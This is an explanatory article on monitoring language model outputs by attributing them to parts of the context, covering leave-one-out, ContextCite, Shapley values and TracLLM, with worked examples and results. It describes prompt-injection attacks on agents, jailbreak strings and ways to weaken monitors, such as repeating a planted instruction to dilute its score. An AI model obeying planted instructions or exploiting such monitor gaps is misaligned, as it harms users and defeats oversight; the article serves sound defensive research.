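# Attribution-based monitoring of language model outputs at inference time

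## What an attribution-based monitor does

An attribution-based monitor supervises a language model at inference time, while the finished model is generating output for users. Each time the model produces something that matters, the monitor calculates an estimate of how much each part of the input influenced that output, and it raises an alarm if the output was influenced by a part that should not have affected it. For example, an assistant should send money because the user asked it to, and its summary of a contract should be based on the contract. Because the monitor runs during generation, there is still a chance to stop or correct what the model does.

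### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In a loop called autoregressive generation, the system picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

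*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates it with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". If the draw gives "all", the network then runs on "So long and thanks for all", and "the" now has a probability of 0.77.

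The probability of a longer output is the product of these steps. If $x$ is the text the model starts from and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens it has already written,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The probability of "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, about 0.34. Over a paragraph the product becomes extremely small, so people work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. For "all the", the sum is −0.82 + −0.26 = −1.08. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely outputs. If deleting an email from the input lowers an output's log-probability by 2.3, the output has become ten times less likely. Long outputs score lower than short ones just because they have more terms, so a monitor that compares outputs of different lengths usually divides each log-probability by the output's number of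 tokens.

### What the model has in front of it

A deployed model's context, the text it starts from, includes much that the user never typed. It normally opens with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the application silently adds before the user's request. Jurafsky and Martin mention a 1,700-word system prompt for one of Anthropic's Claude models. Many applications also search a document collection and paste in the passages they find. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools in a loop, adds the result of every search, file read or bank query to its context, along with its own earlier messages and reasoning. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how such a loop keeps generating data that could be relevant to the next step.

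The network processes all this as one long string of tokens. A monitor needs a record of where each part came from, so the application has to keep one.

### Elements, targets and scores

A context element is one separable part of the model's input. It can be as small as a token, but monitors mostly use bigger pieces. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) lists instruction blocks, user queries, worked examples, retrieved passages, dialogue turns, tool outputs and entries in an agent's memory. Bigger pieces require fewer scores, and an operator can act on them more usefully, for example by removing an email from the context.

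The target is the output being explained, which can be a token, a sentence, a whole answer or a proposed tool call. An attribution score is a number that represents how much an element influenced the target. One such score, the leave-one-out score, is the drop in the target's log-probability when the element is removed. Another is calculated from attention, the mechanism by which the network weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one.

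Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution score is interpretable only once someone has specified the target, the elements eligible for credit and what stays fixed during the calculation. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and we want to know which tokens explain "noir". The correct answer depends on which tokens are eligible. If the model's own output is eligible, much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", since those words help predict the next one. If only the prompt is eligible, the credit goes to "black".

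Nguyen ran a gradient-based attribution method on an open model, OLMoE, as it answered 120 short factual questions. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the rest. The 25% share doesn't show that the question had little influence. When Nguyen held the generated text fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. The designer of a monitor therefore has to decide beforehand whether the model's own earlier output can receive attribution.

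### The behaviour it is meant to catch

Indirect prompt injection can manipulate an agent's behaviour through instructions hidden in external content that the agent reads and may obey. For example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, but a lookup returns planted text telling it to pay Mallory, and the agent proposes a payment to Mallory. The planted text should then have a high attribution score for the payment, and the user's request a low one. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence for tool-using agents, calls this pattern a dominance shift.

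*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Alice example, points out that even in this simple case an honest agent may need a tool to find Alice's account number. The payment then depends on the tool result, as it should, although the user chose the recipient. A high score is evidence of what influenced the payment, but it does not show whether the user authorised it.

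*Unreliable behaviour.* A model might summarise a report and include a sales figure that the report does not contain. The report should have little influence on the figure, because the model produced it from its own preceding words or from something it learned in training. The lookback ratio, which is the share of attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the model's earlier output, should therefore be low. This is weaker evidence than a dominance shift, because a true fact recalled from training can also produce a low ratio. Faulty reasoning is another kind of unreliable behaviour, but monitors for it use the model's internal features more than pieces of context.

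*Harmful behaviour.* A user can jailbreak a model by adding a string of characters that defeats its safety training, so that it complies with a dangerous request. The expected pattern is that the operator's instructions have lost their influence on the output. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attention-based monitor, tests a simple version of this by measuring how much the last token of the prompt attends to the instructions. This is probably the least distinctive of the patterns described here, because when someone asks plainly for something harmful and gets it, the user's request dominates the answer, as it does in ordinary use.

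### From scores to an intervention

Kim and colleagues built their monitor as a software layer between the agent and its tools. In the bank transfer example, the monitor takes the following steps.

1. **Choose the elements and the target.** The monitor divides the context into the user request, trusted material such as the system prompt, and untrusted spans, one for each tool result. The target is the tool call the agent has just proposed. If the call is not a privileged action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, the monitor lets it through without computing anything.
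2. **Compute the scores.** The user request gets one score and every untrusted span gets one. A proxy model, smaller than the agent's own, does the calculation, because commercial models often do not expose the log-probabilities it requires.
3. **Reduce them to a signal.** A context with thirty tool results yields thirty-one numbers, and the monitor has to turn them into something it can act on. In this design it compares each untrusted span's score, per token of the tool call, with the score of the user request.
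4. **Compare the signal with a threshold.** By default the monitor flags any untrusted span that outscores the user request. If the payment to Mallory had a score of 0.1 from the request and 0.9 from a tool result (invented numbers), it would flag that tool result. An operator can set a stricter margin, at the price of flagging more harmless material.
5. **Act.** The monitor has a second model clean the flagged span, taking out instructions and keeping facts. It blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the span, since that reasoning may already repeat the attacker's instruction. Then the agent chooses its action again.

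The last step in this design is a repair, but a monitor could instead block the call, or escalate by asking the user to confirm it or handing it to a slower check that uses more resources. The third step also varies a lot. Bar-Shalom and colleagues replace the simple comparison with a trained neural network that takes in attention values from every layer of the model.

### When it runs

A monitor can run after each token. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compute a new score every token or every few tokens and can halt an answer partway through, so the user receives only the part before the problem began. Such a monitor has to score each token before the rest of the sentence has been generated. It also has to use little compute, since it runs hundreds of times per answer. Theirs added 6 to 8% to generation time on Llama-2-13B, the largest model in their main pool.

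The natural time to run the monitor on an agent is just before a tool call executes. The call is where the damage would happen, and it is a well-defined target for attribution. The agent has already stopped, so a short delay does little harm.

The remaining option is to wait until the answer is complete. The monitor can then score whole sentences, or the whole answer, against every passage in the context. Nguyen adds that when the test alters the context, it must re-score the original answer rather than let the model write a new one, because a new answer is a different target. The drawback is that either the user waits too, or the user has already read the text and the monitor serves only as an audit.

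### How it differs from other monitors

The most common alternative is to have a second language model judge the prompt and answer. This is flexible, but it takes at least one more model run, and the judge sees only the text. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that any such check is limited because an answer the model read in a retrieved document and one it recalled from training can be equally plausible as text. Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), need much less compute. However, they require labelled examples, and a probe trained on one model generally does not work on another. For agents, filters can also scan incoming text for suspicious instructions. *AttriGuard* (2026) argues that attackers can reword those instructions indefinitely, and that the security failure occurs when the agent acts on them. Attribution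 examines the link between the input and what the model did, but does not determine whether that link was legitimate.

### How to measure success

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 privileged tool calls and attackers have manipulated 50 of them. A monitor flags 45 of the manipulated calls and 199 of the other 9,950.

The monitor's recall, the share of bad cases it catches, is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of good cases it flags by mistake, is 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. Even with these rates, its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is only 45 out of 244, or about 18%, so about four in five alarms are false. Accuracy would hide this problem, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.5% of the time. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* gives this as the reason to avoid accuracy when the cases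 of interest are rare.

All these figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect monitor gets 100%. In tests by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, the simple jailbreak signal described above, weak attention to the instructions, averaged 58.5% over six models, which is not much better than chance. AUROC does not account for how rare bad cases are, so a monitor with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

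Attack success rate is the percentage of tasks in which an injected instruction manipulates the agent. It applies to the whole defended system, including any action the monitor takes. A system that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so Kim and colleagues also report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.

The deletion test measures the faithfulness of attribution scores, meaning how well they predict what happens when someone changes the model's input or internals. The tester removes the highest-scored part of the input, then the next highest, and tracks how fast the probability of the original output falls. If the scores are faithful, it falls faster than it does when the tester removes parts in random order. Nguyen's scores on OLMoE beat random orderings for 91% of the target tokens in the deletion test and 78%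 in the insertion test, which starts from an input with those parts missing and restores them in the same order. A monitor with faithful scores can still perform badly if its signal or threshold is badly chosen.

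## Measuring influence by removing parts of the context

The most direct way to find out whether a passage influenced an answer is to remove it and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. The leave-one-out score does this for one context element at a time.

### The leave-one-out score

Suppose a model has answered a question after reading two retrieved passages, A and B. To score passage A, a monitor takes these steps.

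1. It records the answer exactly as the model wrote it.
2. It runs the model on the question, both passages and the recorded answer, and reads off the probability of each answer token given everything before it. The model writes nothing new here. The product of the token probabilities is, say, 0.90.
3. It deletes passage A and leaves the rest of the input alone.
4. It scores the recorded answer again. The probability is now 0.09.
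5. It subtracts the second log-probability from the first: ln 0.90 − ln 0.09 = ln(0.90/0.09) = 2.30.

Without passage B, the answer's probability is still 0.85, so B's score is ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.06. Passage A made the answer ten times more likely, and passage B made almost no difference. A score is negative when the passage made the answer less likely. For example, if removing a third passage raised the probability to 0.95, its score would be −0.05.

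Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score for element $s_i$ as

$$\tau_i = \log P(R \mid Q, C) - \log P(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}),$$

where $R$ is the response, $Q$ the query and $C$ the context.

Both terms must use the same output $R$. Suppose the model answered "Paris" with probability 0.90, and without passage A it would answer "Lyon", also with probability 0.90. Comparing the probabilities of these two answers would give a score of zero, although passage A decided the answer. Scoring "Paris" both times shows how much its probability drops without passage A. Fixing the output also removes the effect of chance, since a model that samples its words can give different answers to the same input.

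### Scoring an element on its own

The reverse of leave-one-out keeps one element and removes the rest of the context. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure single text contribution and defines it as the probability of the original output when the model is given only the instruction and that element. It tests whether the element is enough to produce the output, whereas leave-one-out tests whether the element is necessary.

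Wang and colleagues give one example of each measure failing. In the first, the model must combine two sentences to reach its conclusion. In the second, the context contains a planted instruction to output a date and, elsewhere, a genuine sentence that gives the same date.

| Context | Output | Leave-one-out | Single element |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice is taller than Bob"; "Bob is taller than Charlie" | Alice is taller than Charlie | High for both | Low for both |
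| An order to output April 22, 2025; a true sentence with that release date | April 22, 2025 | Low for both | High for both |

The main weakness of leave-one-out is that it handles repeated information poorly, as in the second row. One remedy is to use Shapley values, which average an element's effect over many combinations of the other elements.

The single-element score also gives every passage a high score when the model already knows the answer from training, because the answer is then likely whichever passage the model sees. Subtracting the log-probability of the answer with no passages corrects for this. The measure probably works better for tracing planted instructions than summaries, because an attacker's text usually contains everything needed to produce the bad output, while a summary draws on many sentences at once.

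### ContextCite

Leave-one-out tests an element in an otherwise full context, and the single-element score tests it in an otherwise empty one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used random subsets in between. Their method, which has the same name as the paper, normally treats each sentence of the context as an element. It draws a set of random subsets, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and scores the original response with each subset as the context. It then fits a linear model to the results:

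$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the subset includes sentence $i$ and 0 otherwise, $p(v)$ is the probability of the response given that subset, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used log-odds because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line. The resulting scores are on a different scale from leave-one-out scores. In the example above, removing passage A lowers the log-odds from 2.20 to −2.31, a fall of 4.51, while its leave-one-out score was 2.30. A threshold set for one method will therefore not work for the other.

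The method fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of them to exactly zero. This is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets the method work with fewer subsets than there are sentences. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences mattered, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects, as a linear model assumes. The approach adapts LIME, a 2016 method that explains a classifier's decision by fitting a simple model to its behaviour on altered inputs.

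For the evaluation, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took up to 1,000 random examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), Hotpot QA (questions that require facts from several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). They generated responses with two open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and attributed each sentence of a response separately. One measure was the fall in log-probability after removing the one, three or five highest-scored context sentences. For the other, the linear datamodeling score, they drew new random subsets of the context sentences, added up the scores in each subset to predict how likely the response would be, and calculated the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities.

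With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. Using 64 to 256 subsets improved it further. ContextCite could not have beaten leave-one-out when only one sentence was removed, because leave-one-out picks the sentence whose removal causes the largest fall. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also did better in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

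These contexts were short by the standards of a working agent. They averaged 32 sentences for the news articles, 42 for Hotpot QA and 166 for TyDi QA, and the researchers left out any example that did not fit in Llama-3-8B's window of 8,192 tokens. Wang and colleagues later compared methods on long contexts, with six models and six datasets, and found ContextCite's performance sub-optimal. Their own method scores groups of passages, keeps the best groups and splits them until single passages remain. It found 89% of the malicious texts that an attack called PoisonedRAG had inserted into one question-answering dataset. *AttnTrace* (2025), which uses attention weights, then reported significantly better results than earlier methods. Both comparisons come from researchers proposing a replacement, but ContextCite's own tests provide no evidence that it works well on contexts of this length.

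Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear model is also inaccurate when many sentences contain the same information, because the response changes only when all of them are removed. They suggest setting aside a few random subsets and checking how well the fitted weights predict the results for them. A monitor could do this for every output it scores, and run a slower check when the fit is poor.

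### Finding planted text and checking statements

If a response follows an injected instruction, the sentence containing that instruction should have the highest score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Model | Successful attacks tested | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instructions | Phi-3-mini | 20 examples | 90% | 100% |
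| Character strings optimised to cause a refusal | Phi-3-mini | 22, from 1,000 attempts | 85% | 85% |
| NeuralExec, an optimised wrapper around an instruction | Llama-3-8B | 91, from 100 attempts | 98.8% | 100% |

According to the paper's summary, planted text ranked first in more than 95% of cases. This holds for the largest set but not for the two small ones.

In one miss, the planted text was an instruction to mention 10-ball in an answer about a Japanese pool player. The model added this false detail to an otherwise ordinary answer, so most of the answer's probability still depended on the genuine article, and ContextCite did not rank the planted sentence first. In another, an optimised string was supposed to make the model refuse to summarise an article about a town in New York, but ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. This attribution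 was probably correct, since the model refused even without the string.

Every context in these tests contained planted text, so the results do not include a false positive rate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose showing the few highest-scoring sentences to a person, which works for investigating after something has gone wrong. But a clean context also has a highest-scoring sentence, so a monitor that raises alarms by itself needs a second criterion, such as the comparison with the user's request that Kim and colleagues use for tool calls.

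The same scores can help check whether a statement is supported, but this takes an additional step. ContextCite identifies the sentences that caused a statement, which may not support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence gets a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore gave the top-scoring sentences back to the model and asked whether the statement followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, Llama-3-8B was substantially better at recognising its own wrong answers this way than when it reread the whole context. Conversely, a sentence that fully supports a statement can score near zero if the model learned the fact in training and did not rely on the sentence.

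### Choosing the elements, the removal method and the target

Scoring smaller parts of the context locates an influence more precisely, but the scores are less reliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that scores for single words on a reading-comprehension dataset predicted the effects of removal less well than sentence scores had. They suggest this is because a statement depends on many words at once, and because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

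An operator can also score large elements first and divide only the important ones. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) scores sentences, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. Results from Liu and colleagues on Hotpot QA support this approach. The score for removing a whole paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so a low-scoring paragraph is unlikely to contain a sentence that matters much. For an agent, the natural elements to score first are tool results, because the operator can trust or distrust each one as a unit. The operator can then score sentences within the important results to find the one that contains the instruction.

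The operator also decides which parts of the input to leave unscored. Monteiro Paes and colleagues exclude system prompts and, in question answering, the question, because they want to explain how a model used a document. An injection monitor could not exclude the user's request, because it has to measure how much that request influenced the action.

The simplest way to remove part of the context is to delete it, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, but deletion can change the meaning of what remains. In their example, a text mentions John, then Charlie, and then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. Deletion can also leave an input unlike anything the model normally reads. Alternatively, a placeholder can replace the removed part, or a second model can fill the gap with different words that fit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried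 using a second model and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement by averaging over all of them. For the prompt token at position $\mu$, their score is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{p'_\mu} P(r \mid p')\, P(p'_\mu \mid \text{the other prompt tokens})}.$$

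The numerator is the probability of response $r$ given the actual prompt $p$. The denominator is a weighted sum of the probabilities of $r$ when each token in the vocabulary is substituted at that position, with each weight set by how well the substitute fits the rest of the prompt. The prompt keeps its length and loses only the information about that one token, so this is a cleaner definition of removal than deletion. However, it is practical only for single tokens, because a passage has far too many possible replacements to sum over.

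*Output length.* Wang and colleagues define leave-one-out with plain probabilities, which would make the scores in the first example 0.81 and 0.05. The elements rank the same either way, but for a whole paragraph all the differences would be too close to zero for a usable threshold. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average log-probabilities over the output's tokens, but this can hide a local influence. If planted text changes one figure in a 50-token summary, and removing that text lowers only the figure's log-probability, by 2.30, the averaged score is just 0.046. The 10-ball attack above succeeded in a similar way, by altering a small part of a long answer.

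The remedy is to make the target a single statement, so that the model's earlier text becomes part of the fixed input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a problem this can cause. For example, a model might read that a man was born in 1990 and write "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence is traced to the source, but the second may not be traced to anything, because removing the source still leaves the birth year in the model's own first sentence. A monitor that scores statements one by one could wrongly flag the age as unsupported.

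### Models that do not return log-probabilities

All of these scores require the probability of text the model has already written. Shilpika and colleagues note that log-probabilities are easy to obtain when the model runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Some interfaces return them for only the few most likely tokens at each position. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that this may not be enough, because removing an important element can make the original words so unlikely that they drop off the list, leaving the monitor without the probabilities it needs to score that element.

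One solution is a proxy model, which only has to score the response that the larger model wrote. Liu and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated highly with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. When they used the small models to discard half of the elements, the remaining half still contained 90% of the important ones. But they chose proxies from the same family as the large model, with the same architecture and training data. The developer of a closed model may not have released a small open model from the same family, and it is unclear from these results whether an unrelated model would do as well.

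A second solution uses only text. The monitor removes an element of the context, has the model answer again and measures how similar the new answer is to the old one. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model asked where Beyoncé was born answers that she was born and raised in Houston. The similarity is 1.0 if the altered passage leads to the same answer, 0.4 if the answer becomes "She was born in Houston", and 0.01 if the model replies that the answer is not in the context. Because the output is no longer fixed, some of the difference may just be rewording. Across several similarity measures, the scores had rank correlations of only 0.37 to 0.58 with scores from log-probabilities.

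Asking the model which parts of the context it used takes less computation than removing parts to measure their influence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this approach by removing the parts that a model ranked highest and measuring how much its summary's score fell. For Granite-3.3-8B on short news summaries, the model's own ranking did worse than leave-one-out, scoring 9.5 against 18.9. For the larger DeepSeek-V3 on a second news dataset, both methods scored 13.5. Wang and colleagues found a worse flaw for security use, which is that injected instructions can make a model cite the wrong passages. An attacker can therefore influence the monitor's evidence as well as the model's answer.

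Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a separate small network to do the attribution. They first collect prompts and responses from the closed model. A network then learns to give a low number, called an energy, to genuine prompt-response pairs and a high one to false pairs. Some false pairs use responses by people or other models, and others combine a piece of one prompt with a piece of another prompt's response. A second network learns to select prompt sentences for a given output sentence. Its training rewards selections that have low energy with the output sentence when the unselected sentences have high energy with it, and penalises selecting too many. The whole system has about 181 million parameters. It needs 20,000 queries to the closed model for training and none afterwards.

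To test faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They then gave the model only the selected facts, then only the remaining ones, and measured how well each set preserved the target sentence. They used three measures: whether the new text still implied the target sentence, how similar in meaning its closest sentence was to the target, and how likely the model still was to produce the original sentence. If the selection is faithful, the selected facts should score much higher than the remaining ones. These are the gaps between the two scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

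| Method | Gap by implication | Gap by similarity | Gap by log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Matching words between fact and output | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Trained network (Rezaee and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| LIME adapted to use only text | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The trained network clearly beats random selection, but LIME, which can require up to 1,000 queries per prompt, beats the network on all three measures. Simple word matching scores best by a wide margin on log-probability, probably because the biographies repeat the facts almost word for word. The faithfulness tests used open models that the researchers treated as closed. For GPT-4o-mini, which is closed, they checked whether the network's selections agreed with those of other language models. The network's top sentence was among Gemini 2.5 Flash's top choices 75% of the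 time, but both could choose a sentence that looks relevant even if it didn't influence the output.

Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. The network learns which sentences tend to go together, and at inference time it never removes anything to see what changes. It is also specific to the task it was trained on. These limits make it a doubtful choice for catching injected instructions, because an attacker can write a sentence unlike any in the training data, and the network cannot check how that sentence affected the model.

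## Assigning credit when context elements repeat each other

Leave-one-out scores fail when the context contains the same information twice. Suppose a model answers a question after reading passage A and an exact copy, passage B. The answer has a probability of 0.90 with either passage or both, and 0.09 with neither. Removing just one passage doesn't change the probability because the other is still there, so both passages score zero. Removing both lowers the answer's log-probability by ln(0.90/0.09) = 2.30, an effect that is missing from the individual scores.

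The problem is older than language models. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, point out that when two inputs are perfectly correlated, removing one at a time makes both look unimportant, however well they predict the outcome.

Real documents also often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long reports, papers and slide decks. In 19.5% of one benchmark's test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the places marked as its source. For example, a report might give the same value in a chart and in the text. An independent review found that the original count had missed some copies, and put the rate nearer a third.

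They then selected facts with copies, hid the marked place, and asked each model the question again. The table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with nothing hidden.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the marked place hidden | Still correct with every known copy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
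| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41 to 56% of the answers passed the first test but failed the second, so they depended on the fact even though hiding one copy of it had no effect. The samples are small, but random masks of the same area changed far fewer answers.

ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random subsets of the context, handles copies somewhat better. Yuan and colleagues found that it split the credit among them. When a fact had copies, the marked passage received about a third of its usual score, and all the copies together received about as much as a single source normally would.

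### Shapley values

Shapley values split credit in a similar way, but with an exact rule. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, define them by imagining that the players arrive one at a time. For a language model, the players are context elements. Each element's contribution is the rise in the output's log-probability when that element joins those already present, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over every possible order:

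$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right].$$

Here $R$ runs over the $n!$ orders of the $n$ elements, $P_i^R$ is the set of elements that arrive before element $i$, and $v(S)$ is the log-probability of the fixed output when the context contains only the elements in $S$.

In the example, whichever of A and B comes first contributes 2.30, and the other contributes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each passage a Shapley value of 1.15. Shapley values always add up to the total effect of the context, elements that always make the same difference get equal values, and an element that never makes a difference gets zero.

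However, Shapley values do not distinguish copies from passages that support the answer only together. Suppose A and B are instead the two sentences about Bob that together show that Alice is taller than Charlie. The answer has a probability of 0.90 when the context includes both sentences and 0.09 when either is missing.

| Relation between A and B | Leave-one-out score of each | Effect of each on its own | Shapley value of each | Effect of removing both |
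|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
| Each needs the other | 2.30 | 0 | 1.15 | 2.30 |

Repeating an instruction also lowers the score of each copy. An instruction that scores 2.30 when an attacker plants it once scores 0.23 per copy when the attacker plants it ten times. If the user's request scores 0.9, a monitor that flags any element scoring higher than the request would catch the single instruction but miss all ten copies.

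*MaxShapley* (2025) uses a different payoff to divide credit among the sources of a search answer. It breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The payoff for a set of sources counts only the highest rating for each point, so overlapping sources split the credit, with more going to the more relevant one. This payoff makes exact Shapley values practical to calculate, but they measure how well a source supports the answer, which may differ from how much it influenced the model.

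### Searching a long context with TracLLM

An exact calculation needs the output's probability for every subset of the context, and the number of subsets doubles with each added element. The usual shortcut is to sample random orders of the elements, but 20 orders of 200 passages still require about 4,000 runs of the model. TracLLM, the search method that Wang and colleagues built for long contexts, reduces the number of runs by scoring groups of passages first, for example when finding the five most influential passages out of 200.

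1. It divides the passages into eight groups of 25.
2. It calculates a Shapley value for each group, treating the group as a single element.
3. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups and discards the rest.
4. It splits each remaining group in half and repeats the scoring until every group is a single passage.

This takes six rounds with at most ten groups in each. With 20 orders per round, the search needs roughly 1,160 runs, and the runs get shorter as it discards passages.

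TracLLM also restricts the average to the largest 20% of an element's contributions, because a sentence that completes an argument contributes nothing in orders where the other half comes later. This should also help with copies. If there are five copies, each comes first in about a fifth of the orders, so averaging the top fifth gives each copy nearly full credit. In one test with five planted documents, the change raised precision from 0.78 to as much as 0.90. TracLLM also runs the search with leave-one-out and single-element scores, and gives each passage the highest of its three scores.

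For the main tests, Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction five times into each of 100 long documents from MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset. They also planted five false passages per question in the database behind a second dataset, NQ, and gave the model 50 retrieved passages. Each method selected five passages as most responsible for the wrong answer. Precision is the share of those five that the attacker planted. Times are in seconds per answer with Llama-3.1-8B.

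| Method | MuSiQue: precision | MuSiQue: seconds | NQ: precision | NQ: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley values, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Single element | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as expected from the example with two copies. The single-element score did about as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time, but these attacks favour it because each planted text is enough on its own to cause the wrong answer. When the attacker planted only one instruction, the single-element score found it in 84% of cases and TracLLM in 93%. Wang and colleagues also tested a pair of texts that work only together. One states Bob's favourite phrase, and the other instructs the model to output that phrase. The single-element score found 14%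 of these texts, and TracLLM found 95%.

TracLLM is too slow to run before each tool call, and it always names five passages. Like ContextCite, it is therefore better suited to investigating an output that someone already knows to be bad. *AttnTrace* later reported a precision of 0.95 on a third dataset, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, and a running time of about 10 seconds per answer, compared with more than 100.

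### Conditional attribution and the RISE score

Conditional attribution gives an element credit only for what the rest of the context does not already supply. Sengupta and colleagues propose a score of this kind, Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation, or RISE. It uses conditional mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps to predict another when everything else is already known. For element $C_i$, target $T$ and the remaining elements $C_{\setminus i}$, it is

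$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(T \mid C_i, C_{\setminus i})}{p(T \mid C_{\setminus i})}\right].$$

The average, $\mathbb{E}$, runs over the contexts the model might receive and the outputs it might produce. Dividing by the total turns these quantities into shares:

$$\text{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

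Covert and colleagues show that when a model predicts as well as possible, the Shapley value of an input's predictive power is a weighted average of its conditional mutual information over every subset of the other inputs. RISE uses only the subset that contains all the other elements, so a passage gets no credit for what it would contribute if its copy were missing.

Sengupta and colleagues call the result an element's unique contribution, which is slightly misleading. *Cross Mutual Information* (2025) points out that conditioning can remove redundant information but can also add information that elements provide only in combination. In the example about heights, each sentence would get credit for a conclusion that neither supports alone.

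### Leave-one-out as a single-case estimate

The expression inside the average has the same form as the leave-one-out score, a difference between two log-probabilities, so a leave-one-out score is an estimate of conditional mutual information from one case. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) averages such differences over a test set to estimate how much information a translation model gets from surrounding sentences. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) computes the same difference for individual sentences and words.

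Even in that one case, the formula and leave-one-out can give different results because they define an element's absence differently. The formula averages the output's probability over everything the element could have contained, given the rest of the context, while leave-one-out uses the model's prediction with the element removed.

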